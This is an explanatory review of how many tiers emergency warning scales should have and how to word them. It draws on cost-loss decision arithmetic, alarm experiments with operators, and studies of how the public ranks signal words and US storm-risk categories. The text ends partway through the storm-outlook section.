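# Choosing the number and wording of tiers in emergency warning scales

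## What a warning tier is for, and when an extra one helps

A warning scale sorts danger into a small number of named tiers. Weather services use such scales for storms, fire agencies for bushfires, health authorities for epidemics and factories for machine faults. Some AI developers now use them for the abilities of their models. The danger itself usually varies continuously, as wind speed and the probability of a dam failing do, so the designer of a scale has to decide how many tiers to use, where each one begins and what to call it.

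*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a marine wind service that uses wind speeds of 25, 34 and 48 knots to separate four categories: no warning, strong wind warning, gale warning and storm warning. Each category is a *tier*. A *threshold* is the condition that moves the scale from one tier to the next, here a wind speed. A *label* is the word, number or colour that names a tier, such as "gale warning". A *call to action* is an instruction that comes with a tier, such as "stay in harbour". A scale can have one without the other. An *intermediate tier* is any tier between normal conditions and the highest tier.

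Wind speed measures how severe an event would be. Most warnings also have to account for the probability that the event will happen, and a label such as "high" does not show whether severity or probability has risen. Mileti and Sorensen's *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), a review for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency of more than 200 studies of warnings, describes risk as a continuum from background probabilities to certainty. It argues that the official's real problem is choosing the point on that continuum at which to tell people to act as if the event will happen.

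Wherever the threshold is set, two errors remain possible. A *false alarm* is a warning after which the danger does not come. A *miss* is a danger that comes without a warning, or without the response it needed. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a service can bring either number to zero by always warning or never warning. Forecasters therefore tend to report both the share of events they warned of and the share of warnings that proved false. One minus the second figure is the positive predictive value, which matters a good deal for workplace alarms.

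Detection and false-alarm figures can mislead even when used together. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, has annual targets for its fire weather warnings. Forecasters should warn of at least 70 per cent of events, and no more than 40 per cent of warnings should be false. An idealised forecaster could begin the year by warning whenever the probability of an event passes about 30 per cent. If, near the end of the year, the detection target is safe but the false-alarm target is not, the best strategy for meeting both is to warn only when an event is nearly certain, even if the weather is no different.

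The usual argument for a high threshold is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to warnings after many false alarms. The evidence for it is unsettled. Mileti and Sorensen class it as a myth, noting that Americans continued to tolerate hurricane evacuation warnings even though 70 per cent were false alarms. But they expect response to fall if false alarms are frequent, nobody explains them and responding is expensive. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a more recent article on whether people tire of protecting themselves, cites many reports of falling compliance after repeated evacuations for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. It adds that evacuating is exhausting, so part of the decline may be due to tiredness rather than disbelief.

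### The public, operators and officials

Much confusion about warning scales comes from treating the public, operators and officials as one group. Members of the public have to protect themselves and their families, and they usually know little about the hazard and have no duty to obey the warning. Operators run the affected plant, vehicle or computer system and deal with warnings routinely. Officials make decisions for other people, and often issue warnings as well as read them.

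Operators see far more alarms than anyone else. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "fail-safe approach" common in safety-related workplaces, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss nothing. Most of the alarms then prove false, and operators who have learned this may react more slowly or not at all. Researchers can measure this cry-wolf effect best among operators, though even there the results vary. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies of collision warnings in which drivers complied about equally whatever the rate of false alarms.

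Officials weigh more than the danger when they decide whether to order an evacuation. In 1965, with a tsunami possibly on its way, local officials in Crescent City, California, feared public sanctions if they called another evacuation and no wave came. At Mount St Helens, the evacuation boundaries shifted partly to divide the cost of manning roadblocks between two counties. Several local governments that had ordered needless evacuations for Hurricane Allen declined to order one for Hurricane Alicia in 1983 because they feared being wrong again. Mileti and Sorensen, who collected these cases, found little evidence that false alarms make the public respond less well to later warnings, but the Alicia case suggests that they can make officials more reluctant to act.

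As a remedy, they suggest a plan that sorts events into categories, each with actions fixed in advance. For an official, then, a tier is largely a commitment, made before an emergency, to take certain actions. Without that commitment, officials still have to make the hard decisions about how to respond when a warning arrives. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a systematic review, describes a cyclone warning on India's east coast in December 2003 that covered the storm and its likely effects but contained no advice on evacuation, so administrators in each district had to decide that for themselves.

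### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen divide people's response to a warning into stages. A person has to hear the warning, attach a meaning to it, believe it, see that it applies to them personally and decide what to do. People look for confirmation throughout. The process can fail at any stage. For example, when two people hear the same flood warning, one may picture a wall of water and the other a wet street, and some people treat a 50 per cent chance as a certainty while others treat it as unlikely. Not everybody goes through the stages in the same order, and some people skip a few.

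*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) recasts this sequence as a series of questions. Before any of them arises, the person must receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand its words, which rules out "millirem" and "hypocentre" for most audiences. The person then asks whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to act now. They move on to the next question once they have a clear answer. If they don't have one, they stop to look for it, which means working out what information is missing, where to get it and whether it can wait.

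That search takes time. When a disaster is imminent, people may contact one person after another over minutes or hours. They ring relatives and neighbours to ask about their plans, and so many call at once that the phone lines jam. Authorities are too busy to answer, and families want to be together before they leave. In *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors*, a study of online comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China, comments during the warning phase were mostly questions about when the storm would land, how strong the wind would be and whether work would be off.

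Lindell and Perry note that successfully confirming a warning can make people more likely to comply eventually, though it necessarily delays them. A message that leaves too much open can keep people asking and interpreting until they no longer have time to get away. An extremely credible source can sometimes get immediate compliance with an order alone, but most sources are not that credible.

A clear instruction shortens the time people spend looking for information before they act, because it answers questions they would otherwise have to research. Instructions need to be more specific than officials tend to assume. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of "get to high ground", which is poor guidance because people differ on what counts as high; "ground higher than the top of City Hall" is better. Lindell and Perry similarly criticize advice to boil drinking water, which often leaves households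 unsure about making ice, brushing their teeth and washing salad. The reason for an instruction also matters, because most people will not follow one that makes no sense to them. According to Mileti and Sorensen, people seek confirmation most when the original warning lacked detail or was not repeated.

Some evidence suggests that people's views of a protective action can matter more than their views of the danger. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports telephone surveys of 400 residents of a petrochemical town in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective action, and of the norms held by those around them, predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors during a chemical release, but how threatening they found the hazard did not. The surveys covered only one town and measured intentions rather than behaviour. Mileti and Peek (2000)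 say that people evacuate or shelter when they believe both that they are in imminent danger and that the action suits the circumstances.

From a tier's label alone, people can learn whether there is a threat and perhaps how large it is, but not what to do about it. An intermediate label may well lead them to think they can wait before acting. It is uncertain how far this applies to emergencies that unfold in minutes. In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen could not find any studies of public response to an event that left people less than half an hour to act.

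### A tier must change some action

If people understand a warning and can act on it, how many tiers can they use? Weather forecasters have a simple model for the case of one protective action. Protection costs C and prevents a loss L if the event occurs. The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability p multiplied by L, so protection is worthwhile once p reaches C/L. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives this threshold for decisions about treating roads, provided the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast chance of 10 per cent occur one time in ten. If treating a road costs 5 and leaving it icy costs 100, it should be treated once the chance of ice reaches 5 per cent. Thresholds this low are normal for severe weather, where *GenCast* (2023), a paper on medium-range weather forecasting, takes C/L ratios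 of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical.

When there is only one protective action to choose, the scale needs one probability threshold, which separates two tiers. A hypothetical operator has three options. Continuing as normal costs nothing unless disaster strikes, when the loss is 100. Restricting operations costs 5 and cuts that loss to 40. Shutting down costs 30 and removes the loss. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected cost is 100p for continuing, 5 + 40p for restricting and 30 for shutting down.

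| Probability of disaster | Continue | Restrict | Shut down | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7 | 30 | Continue |
| 20% | 20 | 13 | 30 | Restrict |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | 30 | Restrict |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 30 | Restrict |
| 80% | 80 | 37 | 30 | Shut down |

Continuing and restricting have the same expected cost when 100p = 5 + 40p, which gives p = 5/60, or about 0.083. Restricting and shutting down have the same expected cost when 5 + 40p = 30, which gives p = 25/40, or 0.625. So the operator needs two thresholds and three tiers. The intermediate tier helps most at a probability of 30 per cent, where restricting has an expected cost of 17, compared with 30 for either continuing or shutting down.

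Suppose next that the designer divides the middle band at 0.3 and labels the halves "elevated" and "high". The operator restricts operations in both, so expected costs do not fall, and people have one more threshold to dispute and one more label to learn. If every extra tier were like this one, the right number of tiers would be the number of actions worth taking.

Some available actions, however, are never worth taking. Suppose restricting operations still costs 5 but cuts the loss only to 90. It now beats continuing only when p is above 0.5, and beats shutting down only when p is below about 0.28. No probability satisfies both, so restricting is never the best choice and a tier for it is useless. In general, a half-measure can be the best choice only if the share of the loss it prevents is larger than its cost as a share of the full measure's cost. Restricting costs a sixth of what shutting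 down costs. It prevented 60 per cent of the loss in the original example, but prevents only 10 per cent here. A designer who wants an intermediate tier should be able to name a half-measure that passes this test.

These examples vary only the probability. A severity scale, like the one the marine wind service uses, can follow the same logic with one probability for every threshold between tiers. In the framework of Taggart and colleagues, the designer first decides how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is weighted 0.7 and a false alarm 0.3, the forecaster issues the highest warning whose minimum wind speed has more than a 30 per cent chance of being exceeded.

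Medicine uses a similar structure, but its intermediate action is to find out more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the treatment, and a National Academies text on diagnostic tests gives an example where it probably could not. An abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 0.98 and a normal one leaves it at 0.76, so a doctor who would treat at either figure learns nothing useful. "Investigate" can therefore be the call to action for an intermediate tier, provided that some possible finding would change the warning level. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues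 that the classic model recommends too little testing, because it treats graded results as simply positive or negative.

Real thresholds are harder to set than the arithmetic suggests. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested machine-learning forecasts on the past records of several volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs 0.5 million US dollars and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of 20 million. A miss then costs 4 million on average, and the ratio of the two costs would put the threshold at 0.125. They set it at 0.6, which they described as deliberately precautionary, and still found that the forecasts saved 36 per cent compared with having none. The most likely explanation for the gap between the two thresholds is that the model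 outputs a score and not a calibrated probability, in which case the ratio can't be applied to it directly.

At Ontake in Japan, the same exercise cut losses by about 90 per cent but produced 40 false alarms for one eruption. Ardid and colleagues conclude that avoiding misses matters more than accuracy, as long as the public continues to trust and comply with warnings. That condition is important because, if repeated false alarms make people slower to leave the mountain, they will add to the losses in the next eruption.

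### Where the rule needs adjusting

The invented operator had one set of costs, but real audiences have many. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that with a 10 per cent chance of rain, users whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10 per cent should take precautions and the rest should not. The disagreement becomes worse with several tiers. A second operator with the same options but a shutdown cost of 10 should shut down at a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.625, which leaves only a narrow range in which restricting makes sense. Restricting costs at most 45 even if disaster is certain, so a third operator with a shutdown cost of 60 should never shut down, and no single upper threshold suits all three.

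Taggart and colleagues accept that a service cannot maximise the benefit to a mixed group of users. It could instead publish the probability and let each user apply their own threshold. They agree that forecasts should generally be probabilistic, but defend categories where the message has to be simple or trigger a definite action, with public warnings as their leading example. A designer can also write different calls to action for different audiences under one label, so that a hospital starts moving patients at a tier where most households only pack. A tier may then be worth having even if it changes nothing for most people who see it.

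Preparation is harder to account for because its benefit comes later. Suppose the original operator has a fourth option, which is to get the crew ready at a cost of 1. Suppose also that half of all disasters give an unmistakable sign a few hours ahead, and that only a crew already standing by can shut down in that time. A prepared operator then pays 30 for a late shutdown in half the disasters and loses 100 in the other half, an average of 65, so the expected cost of preparing is 1 + 65p. If preparing and restricting are alternatives, preparing has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.03 and 0.16. This adds a tier at the bottom of the scale, even though the danger hasn't changed and preparing makes nobody safer until the sign comes. The new tier still fits the rule, since getting ready is an action, but a designer who counts only measures that reduce harm immediately would leave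 it out.

Whether people use a preparatory tier in this way is an empirical question. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls it logical to hypothesise that people with supplies already packed will delay less, but the passage establishes no more than that hypothesis. An earlier start would ease most of the obstacles that Lindell and Perry list (no car at home, nowhere to go, family members scattered). But they also report that people who believe they have more time than they need use it to gather information and protect property, and that many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute to leave. A "get ready" tier implies that it is not yet time to leave, so people may wait for the next tier. If the danger arrives first, the intermediate tier has produced a miss.

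So far we have assumed that the sender of a warning wants only to inform, but senders often want a particular reaction too. Officials may want people to respond less than they would if fully informed, because they fear panic, or more, because they fear blame. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when a better-informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the band in which the exact value lies. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more the messages can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

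Lecture slides from Columbia University give a version simple enough to compute, in which danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and the receiver always wants to react more strongly than the sender would like, by a fixed gap. Each band must then be narrower than the one below it by four times the gap. A gap of 0.02 allows up to five bands. A gap of 0.1 allows up to two, from 0 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1. At 0.25 or more there is only one band, so the message conveys nothing. The widest band is at the bottom because a sender known to play down danger cannot make "low danger" mean anything precise.

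Adding more labels does not help such a sender. If the gap is 0.1, receivers who understand the sender's motives will treat a five-tier scale as if it had two tiers. The model assumes that senders lose nothing by issuing a warning and that receivers fully understand their motives. A sender who orders an evacuation loses money and reputation, so the order may be more believable than the model implies.

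## Experiments with alarms of two to five stages

In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed that an alarm should show how likely it is that there is a real problem, instead of just being on or off. They tested the idea on people who had to keep a moving cursor on target while dealing with alerts. According to Wickens and Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, graded alerts helped people handle the alerts when the cursor was hard to control, but made no difference to how well they controlled it. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that only four people took part, so the experiment could do little more than suggest a hypothesis.

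Later researchers, many of them at the Technical University of Berlin, tested the hypothesis on larger groups. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how many tiers a warning scale should have, though only for operators. Researchers in this field call tiers "stages" and count the normal state as one of them, so an on-off alarm has two stages and an alarm with green, yellow and red lights has three.

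### One threshold or several

An alarm system takes a reading, such as a temperature, and compares it with a threshold. Faulty equipment tends to give higher readings than healthy equipment, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two average readings in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the reading doesn't help distinguish faulty equipment from healthy equipment.

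The main Berlin experiments used a d′ of 1.7 and batches of 100 containers of a chemical, about 30 of them faulty. With a threshold slightly below the average reading for a healthy container, the alarm catches 29 of the 30 faults but also goes off for 39 of the 70 healthy containers. Raising the threshold by a little more than one standard deviation reduces the false alarms to about 11, but also reduces the faults caught to about 23. Designers of safety systems usually prefer the lower threshold.

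A *likelihood alarm* keeps the lenient threshold and adds a stricter one above it. A reading between the two produces a warning, and a reading above both produces an alarm. The operator learns more about what the machine measured, although the machine measures containers no better than before. A likelihood alarm grades each event once, by the strength of the signal. Wiczorek and Manzey distinguish this from a car's collision warning, which may begin as a mild alert and become urgent if the driver does nothing.

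### Positive predictive value and the cry-wolf effect

From experience, an operator mostly learns the *positive predictive value* of each kind of alert, the share that turn out to be true. For the lenient alarm above, it is 29/68, or 43 per cent.

An alarm's positive predictive value depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the alarm is. If a share b of cases is faulty, and the alarm goes off in a share h of faulty cases and a share f of healthy ones, the positive predictive value is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an engine alarm that detected 99 per cent of problems and had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Problems had a 1 per cent chance of arising each second. In half an hour the alarm went off correctly 18 times and falsely 82 times, a positive predictive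 value of 18 per cent. If the chance of a problem were one in 10,000, the same alarm would be right about once in 500 alerts.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how the share of true alarms affects operators' responses in four experiments with 256 people. In one, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers, and they had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, depending on the group. By the second block of trials, the 10 per cent group answered about 16 per cent of its alarms, while the 70 and 90 per cent groups answered nearly all of theirs.

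Individual responses varied widely around the averages. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Another 16 answered some alarms and ignored others, and the share they answered was often not far above the share that were true, a pattern researchers call probability matching. The remaining three answered almost every alarm.

This is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists among operators, and Wickens and Colcombe also found that student pilots complied less as their alerts became more prone to false alarms. But ignoring such alarms isn't necessarily a mistake. The students in Berlin gained two points for a correct decision, lost two for a wrong one, and had no other information about the container. When fewer than half the alarms were true, they could score the most by ignoring them all. The groups with unreliable alarms also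 did better at ordering supplies, since they wasted less time on containers. So the experiment shows that people adjust, sometimes clumsily, to a reliability they know, but not that false alarms make them distrust a warning they have good reason to believe.

Manzey and colleagues also found that students ignored far fewer alarms when they could look up data that confirmed or refuted them. The benefit persisted when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks affected it.

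### Adding a third and a fourth stage

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk reported the fullest test of the number of stages in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). They divided 44 master's students into three groups, each with a different alarm. All the students used the same simulated plant, with the same competing task and no way to check an alert. The alarms differed only in how they graded alerts, and each had a d′ of 1.7 and produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. The students practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and the researchers then told them exactly how reliable each colour was. In the experiment itself, the students handled another 100 containers without feedback.

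| Alarm | Alerts and share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 68 red (43%) | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | 16 red (88%) | 16 of 16 |
| | 52 yellow (29%) | 12 of 52 |
| Four stages | 16 red (88%) | 16 of 16 |
| | 18 amber (50%) | 12 of 18 |
| | 34 yellow (18%) | 1 of 34 |

Students with two stages ignored nearly half of all alerts. Students with more stages ignored slightly more, but these were the alerts least likely to be true. Wrong decisions fell with each added stage, and both drops were statistically significant. Almost all the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers that students let through, which matters more for safety, did not differ significantly among the groups.

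These figures allow a rough estimate of errors, because students could not tell a true yellow alert from a false one. The expected average number of wrong responses to alerts is about 35 with two stages, 22 with three and 18 with four. For true alerts ignored, the expected averages are about 13, 12 and 9. With groups of about 15 people, the experiment could easily fail to detect a real difference that small, so it does not settle whether extra stages slightly reduce the number of true alerts ignored.

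The same arithmetic shows that the fourth stage helped by changing where students made their extra repairs, although it could not improve the best possible score. A needless repair and a miss each lost the operator two points. With three stages, the best policy is to answer red and ignore yellow, which gives 17 wrong decisions. With four, the best policy also gives 17, because half the amber alerts are true and an operator scores the same by answering them as by ignoring them. Students with three stages made 12 repairs across 52 yellow warnings, and most of those repairs were needless. Students with four stages made their 12 extra repairs on amber alerts, where guessing did not lower their score.

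The fourth stage would have been more useful under some other penalties. If a miss were three times as bad as a needless repair, an operator should answer any alert with more than a 25 per cent chance of being true. With three stages, the operator would have to answer all the yellow warnings. With four, the operator can answer amber warnings and ignore yellow ones, which avoids 28 needless repairs but adds six misses. If a miss were five times as bad, however, the operator should answer every alert, and an alarm with two stages would be enough.

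### Did people use all four stages?

Wiczorek and colleagues suggested another explanation for their result. Students with four stages responded to nearly all red and amber alarms but almost no yellow ones, roughly as they would have treated an on-off alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. They may have mentally reduced the four stages to two. If so, the improvement came from a better-placed threshold, and a stricter two-stage alarm should work just as well.

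Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, built that stricter alarm and compared it with the other three, using 60 students (59 in the analysis). About 69 per cent of the stricter alarm's alerts were true. Its users all made the same number of errors, apparently because they all responded to every alert and trusted every green light. They missed the fewest faults and were best at telling faulty containers from healthy ones.

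Users of the lenient alarm missed more faults than users of the strict one because they ignored so many true alerts. This surprised the researchers, since at these settings the strict alarm fails to go off for about a quarter of faults and the lenient alarm for about one in 30. Wiczorek and Manzey cite an earlier hint of this result from Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), who found that a likelihood alarm with a lenient lower threshold did no better than an on-off alarm that was prone to misses.

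Most students whose alarm had four stages merged some of them. Ten of the 14 ignored at least nine in ten yellow warnings, treating yellow much like green, and half of them answered at least nine in ten amber warnings, treating amber much like red. But the merging was incomplete, and those who still hesitated over amber would have missed faults that users of the strict alarm repaired.

The experiment also did not confirm some of the earlier findings. The four-stage alarm was significantly better than the lenient on-off alarm at telling faulty containers from healthy ones, but the three-stage alarm was not, and the three-stage and four-stage alarms did not differ significantly. The advantage of four stages over three is therefore less certain than the 2014 experiment suggested.

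Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, reported a third Berlin experiment, which compared alarms of three, four and five stages with 48 people. Participants made a higher share of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, and there was no significant difference between four and five. The researchers concluded that four is best. A more cautious reading is that any benefit from a fifth stage was too small for them to detect. They did not test an on-off alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether a strict one would have beaten all three.

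Zirk and colleagues describe two older experiments that included alarms with more than five stages. Shurtleff (1991) asked people to identify shapes as friends or foes with the help of an on-off alarm or one with four, six or eight stages. People did better with four or eight stages than with the on-off alarm, but no graded alarm was better than another. St. John and Manes (2002) found that people did better in a visual search with six stages than with two. Neither experiment included a three-stage alarm or a stricter on-off alarm, so the gains may come from having more than two stages, whatever the number, or only from where the thresholds were set.

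The main evidence against graded alarms comes from a cockpit simulation. Wickens and Colcombe had 12 student pilots steer with a joystick while a display warned of other aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert had two levels, and the other added a "maybe" level for aircraft that would pass at about three or four miles, close to the three-mile limit that defined a conflict. Over two experiments, they found no benefit from the extra level. In the first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard, the reverse of what Sorkin and colleagues had found about workload. Wiczorek and Manzey object that a system graded by distance may not be a likelihood alarm. The objection is fair for research on likelihood alarms, but the result is still relevant to designers of public warning scales, many of which also grade distance,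 size or severity.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a strict on-off alarm since 2019. More recent work involving Manzey has addressed other questions. For example, *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, by Rieger, Koob and colleagues, uses mathematical models of how people make decisions to study yes-or-no responses to alarms.

### When operators can do something in between

In all three Berlin comparisons, the students could only repair the container or leave it. The rule that a tier should change some action implies that two stages are enough for such a task, provided the threshold is well placed. The strict on-off alarm succeeded, as the rule predicts. A fairer test of an intermediate stage would give people an intermediate action to take.

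Wiczorek and Manzey ran an experiment with 60 people. Half had an on-off alarm and half had one with three stages, and half of each group could check a container before deciding. Among those who could check, users of the on-off alarm checked 92 per cent of alerts. Users of the three-stage alarm checked 92 per cent of amber warnings but only 37 per cent of red alarms, and responded to most of the other red alarms by repairing immediately. They had come to treat amber as a signal to check, and often treated red as a signal to repair.

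The two groups that could check made equally few wrong decisions about containers, far fewer than the groups that could not. Of these two, the group with the three-stage alarm spent less time on checks and completed more orders. Among the groups that could not check, users of the three-stage alarm made fewer errors and completed more orders. The check in this experiment was quick and always gave the right answer, which Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge is rarely true in a real plant.

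In the study by Bustamante and Bliss, participants could also check an alert before acting on it. Thirty students did a simulated flight task in which an alert prompted them to look at the oil temperature and pressure of two engines, then decide whether to correct a problem. Every student used both an on-off alarm and a likelihood alarm. The likelihood alarm marked 16 of the 100 alerts in a session "danger" and the other 84 "warning". Fourteen of the "danger" alerts and four of the "warning" alerts were true. Students checked 80 per cent of true alerts and 27 per cent of false ones with the likelihood alarm, compared with 56 per cent and 54 per cent with the on-off alarm. The increase for true alerts was largest when students were busiest.

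Four true problems per session nevertheless fell in the "warning" group, where 95 per cent of alerts were false. Putting false alarms in a low tier can make the high tier credible, but real emergencies in the low tier then get less attention. How much this matters depends on whether anyone still responds to the low tier. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) states the principle that every alarm should have a defined response in *Why is alarm management an issue?*. It gives the example of the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident.

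Industry commonly uses three priorities and tries to keep the highest one rare. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites a recommendation from an engineering users' association that 5 per cent of alarms should have high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. The experiments lend some support to a top tier with few, reliable alarms, but they did not test those proportions. In the Berlin alarms with more than two stages, nearly a quarter of alerts were red.

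### What carries over to emergencies

The people most like these students are operators who deal with many alerts a day, act on each within seconds and find out later whether they were right. Two findings seem fairly safe to apply to them. The share of alerts that are true strongly affects response, and people tend to merge stages that call for the same action. Australian focus groups also merged levels when discussing fire danger ratings, which suggests that the habit extends beyond control rooms. The evidence for a preference for four stages is much weaker, since it comes from small groups of students and one set of penalties.

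Before the main experiment, the Berlin students practised on 100 containers, heard a sound when they were wrong and learned the exact reliability of each colour. People who receive emergency warnings usually have neither this practice nor this information. A household may see the top tier of a flood scale once or twice in a lifetime, so it has no record from which to estimate a positive predictive value. For a new kind of danger, the issuing agency may not have one either. Finer grades of likelihood are of little use to people who don't know how reliable each grade is.

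Faults were also far more common in these experiments than real emergencies are. Zirk and colleagues made 30 per cent of containers faulty so that a short session would include enough faults, and they acknowledge that real rates are often much lower. When danger is rare, most top-tier warnings may be false unless the evidence behind them is very strong. No group in their experiment faced both a top tier that was usually wrong and a disaster if they ignored it. In the 2014 experiment, a wrong decision cost only four euro cents.

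For the same reason, the strict alarm's success gives little support for strict thresholds in emergencies. Its users did well because a miss was no worse for them than a needless repair, and because they would have ignored a large share of true alerts from a less strict alarm. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would build an alarm prone to misses if they could be held responsible for them, and they suggest four stages as a compromise. They make an exception for medicine, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually and a strict alarm may go off late rather than not at all. The exception could apply to other dangers that build up slowly, if people could still respond in time after a late alarm.

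These experiments could not show whether an intermediate tier makes people wait. On a public warning scale, amber may turn to red a few hours later, so a person can put off acting until it does. In the Berlin plant, each container received one colour and left after a few seconds, so a student who ignored an amber light never got a red one for the same container.

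## Signal words and storm categories: do people rank the labels as intended?

Someone who reads "warning" on a drum of solvent, or hears that their county is at "enhanced" risk of tornadoes, must infer the danger from the label, without the practice the Berlin students had. At a minimum, people should rank the labels in the intended order. Researchers have tested whether they do, both for the words on product and workplace signs and for the words US forecasters use for storms. In both cases, most people recognise the strongest word but disagree about the ones below it.

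### Danger, warning and caution

The American standard for product safety labels, ANSI Z535.4, ranks three *signal words*. "Danger" is for a hazard that will kill or seriously injure anyone who does not avoid it, "warning" is for one that could, and "caution" is for one that could cause a minor or moderate injury. "Danger" therefore differs from "warning" in probability, while "warning" differs from "caution" mainly in severity. The international standard, ISO 3864-2, uses the same words, according to *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels* (In Compliance Magazine). US pesticide labels also use them, but to grade how poisonous a product is in the short term, according to the National Pesticide Information Center's *Signal Words Fact Sheet*.

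Researchers measure what a signal word conveys by asking people to rate how hazardous a product labelled with it seems, or how careful they would be with the product. They call the result the word's *arousal strength*. Hellier and Edworthy, among others, recommend matching the strongest words to the worst hazards, which is possible only if people know the words and broadly agree on the ratings. In *Strength And Understanding Of Signal Words By Elementary And Middle School Students*, Silver and Wogalter (1991) had pupils rate a range of signal words and drew up short lists of those that more than 95 per cent, or more than 99 per cent, of the youngest pupils (fourth and fifth graders) understood.

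When researchers combined "danger", "warning" and "caution" with white, yellow, orange and red backgrounds, people agreed most about "danger" on red. On average they ranked "warning" above "caution", though with some disagreement, and they agreed little about which colours suited those two words. Several other experiments found no consistent difference among the three words. People are even less likely to read finer distinctions as intended. The US standard for signs once used "caution" with an alert symbol for hazards to people and without it for hazards to property, but 59 students rated the version without the symbol as conveying something significantly more severe than property damage.

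Readers' hazard ratings also depend on the product. In one experiment, 124 undergraduates rated labels for three products (muriatic acid, a household cleaner and crayons), with five signal words printed in four colours. The acid received by far the highest hazard ratings. Black lettering conveyed the most hazard, followed by blue, red and orange, so the ranking of colours for sign backgrounds does not apply to lettering.

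*Printed Warning Statements and Signal Words on Intended Carefulness* reports that people said they would be more careful when the same warning began with "deadly" rather than "danger", and that any signal word was better than none. Using a stronger word for the top tier can therefore help with the worst hazards, but designers still have no reliable way to separate the two lower tiers by wording alone.

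### Why US storm forecasters added two categories

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes the convective outlook, a map of how likely tornadoes, damaging winds and large hail are within 25 miles of any point. According to *Colorful Language* (Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, 2021), regular outlooks began in 1973 with areas of "moderate" and "high" risk, and forecasters soon added "slight" below them. Forecasters assigned the categories by judgement until 2003, when the centre tied each one to forecast probabilities. The centre designed the outlook for use inside government, but broadcasters and social media users now pass it on to the public.

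"Slight" covered several probability thresholds, and emergency managers wanted to see them on the main map. The managers used "moderate" and "high" as triggers for emergency operations, and neither they nor Craig Fugate, then head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, wanted those categories changed. So in 2014 the centre added "marginal" below "slight" and split off the upper part of "slight" as "enhanced slight". It then shortened that name to "enhanced" because of technological constraints, according to *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation* (Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues, 2022). From lowest to highest, the scale now runs marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate, high.

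A tier should change what people do, and the new "enhanced" tier does this for emergency managers. In their research review *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook*, Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2021) cite a survey in which managers generally took protective action once their area was at "enhanced" risk. But the name is a problem because "enhanced" has no obvious place in a list that also contains "moderate", whereas "enhanced slight" clearly belongs just above "slight". The centre surveyed users on its website and adopted the new scale although the results did not establish that people could interpret it. Its leaders expected controversy over the names, so they tied each category to a colour and a number.

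### How the public orders the words

In 2019 Ernst and colleagues asked a representative sample of 3,006 US adults to rank the five words from lowest to highest risk. The words were shown in random order and without a map. Only 6.8 per cent of respondents gave the official order. The most common answer, given by 16.8 per cent, was slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high.

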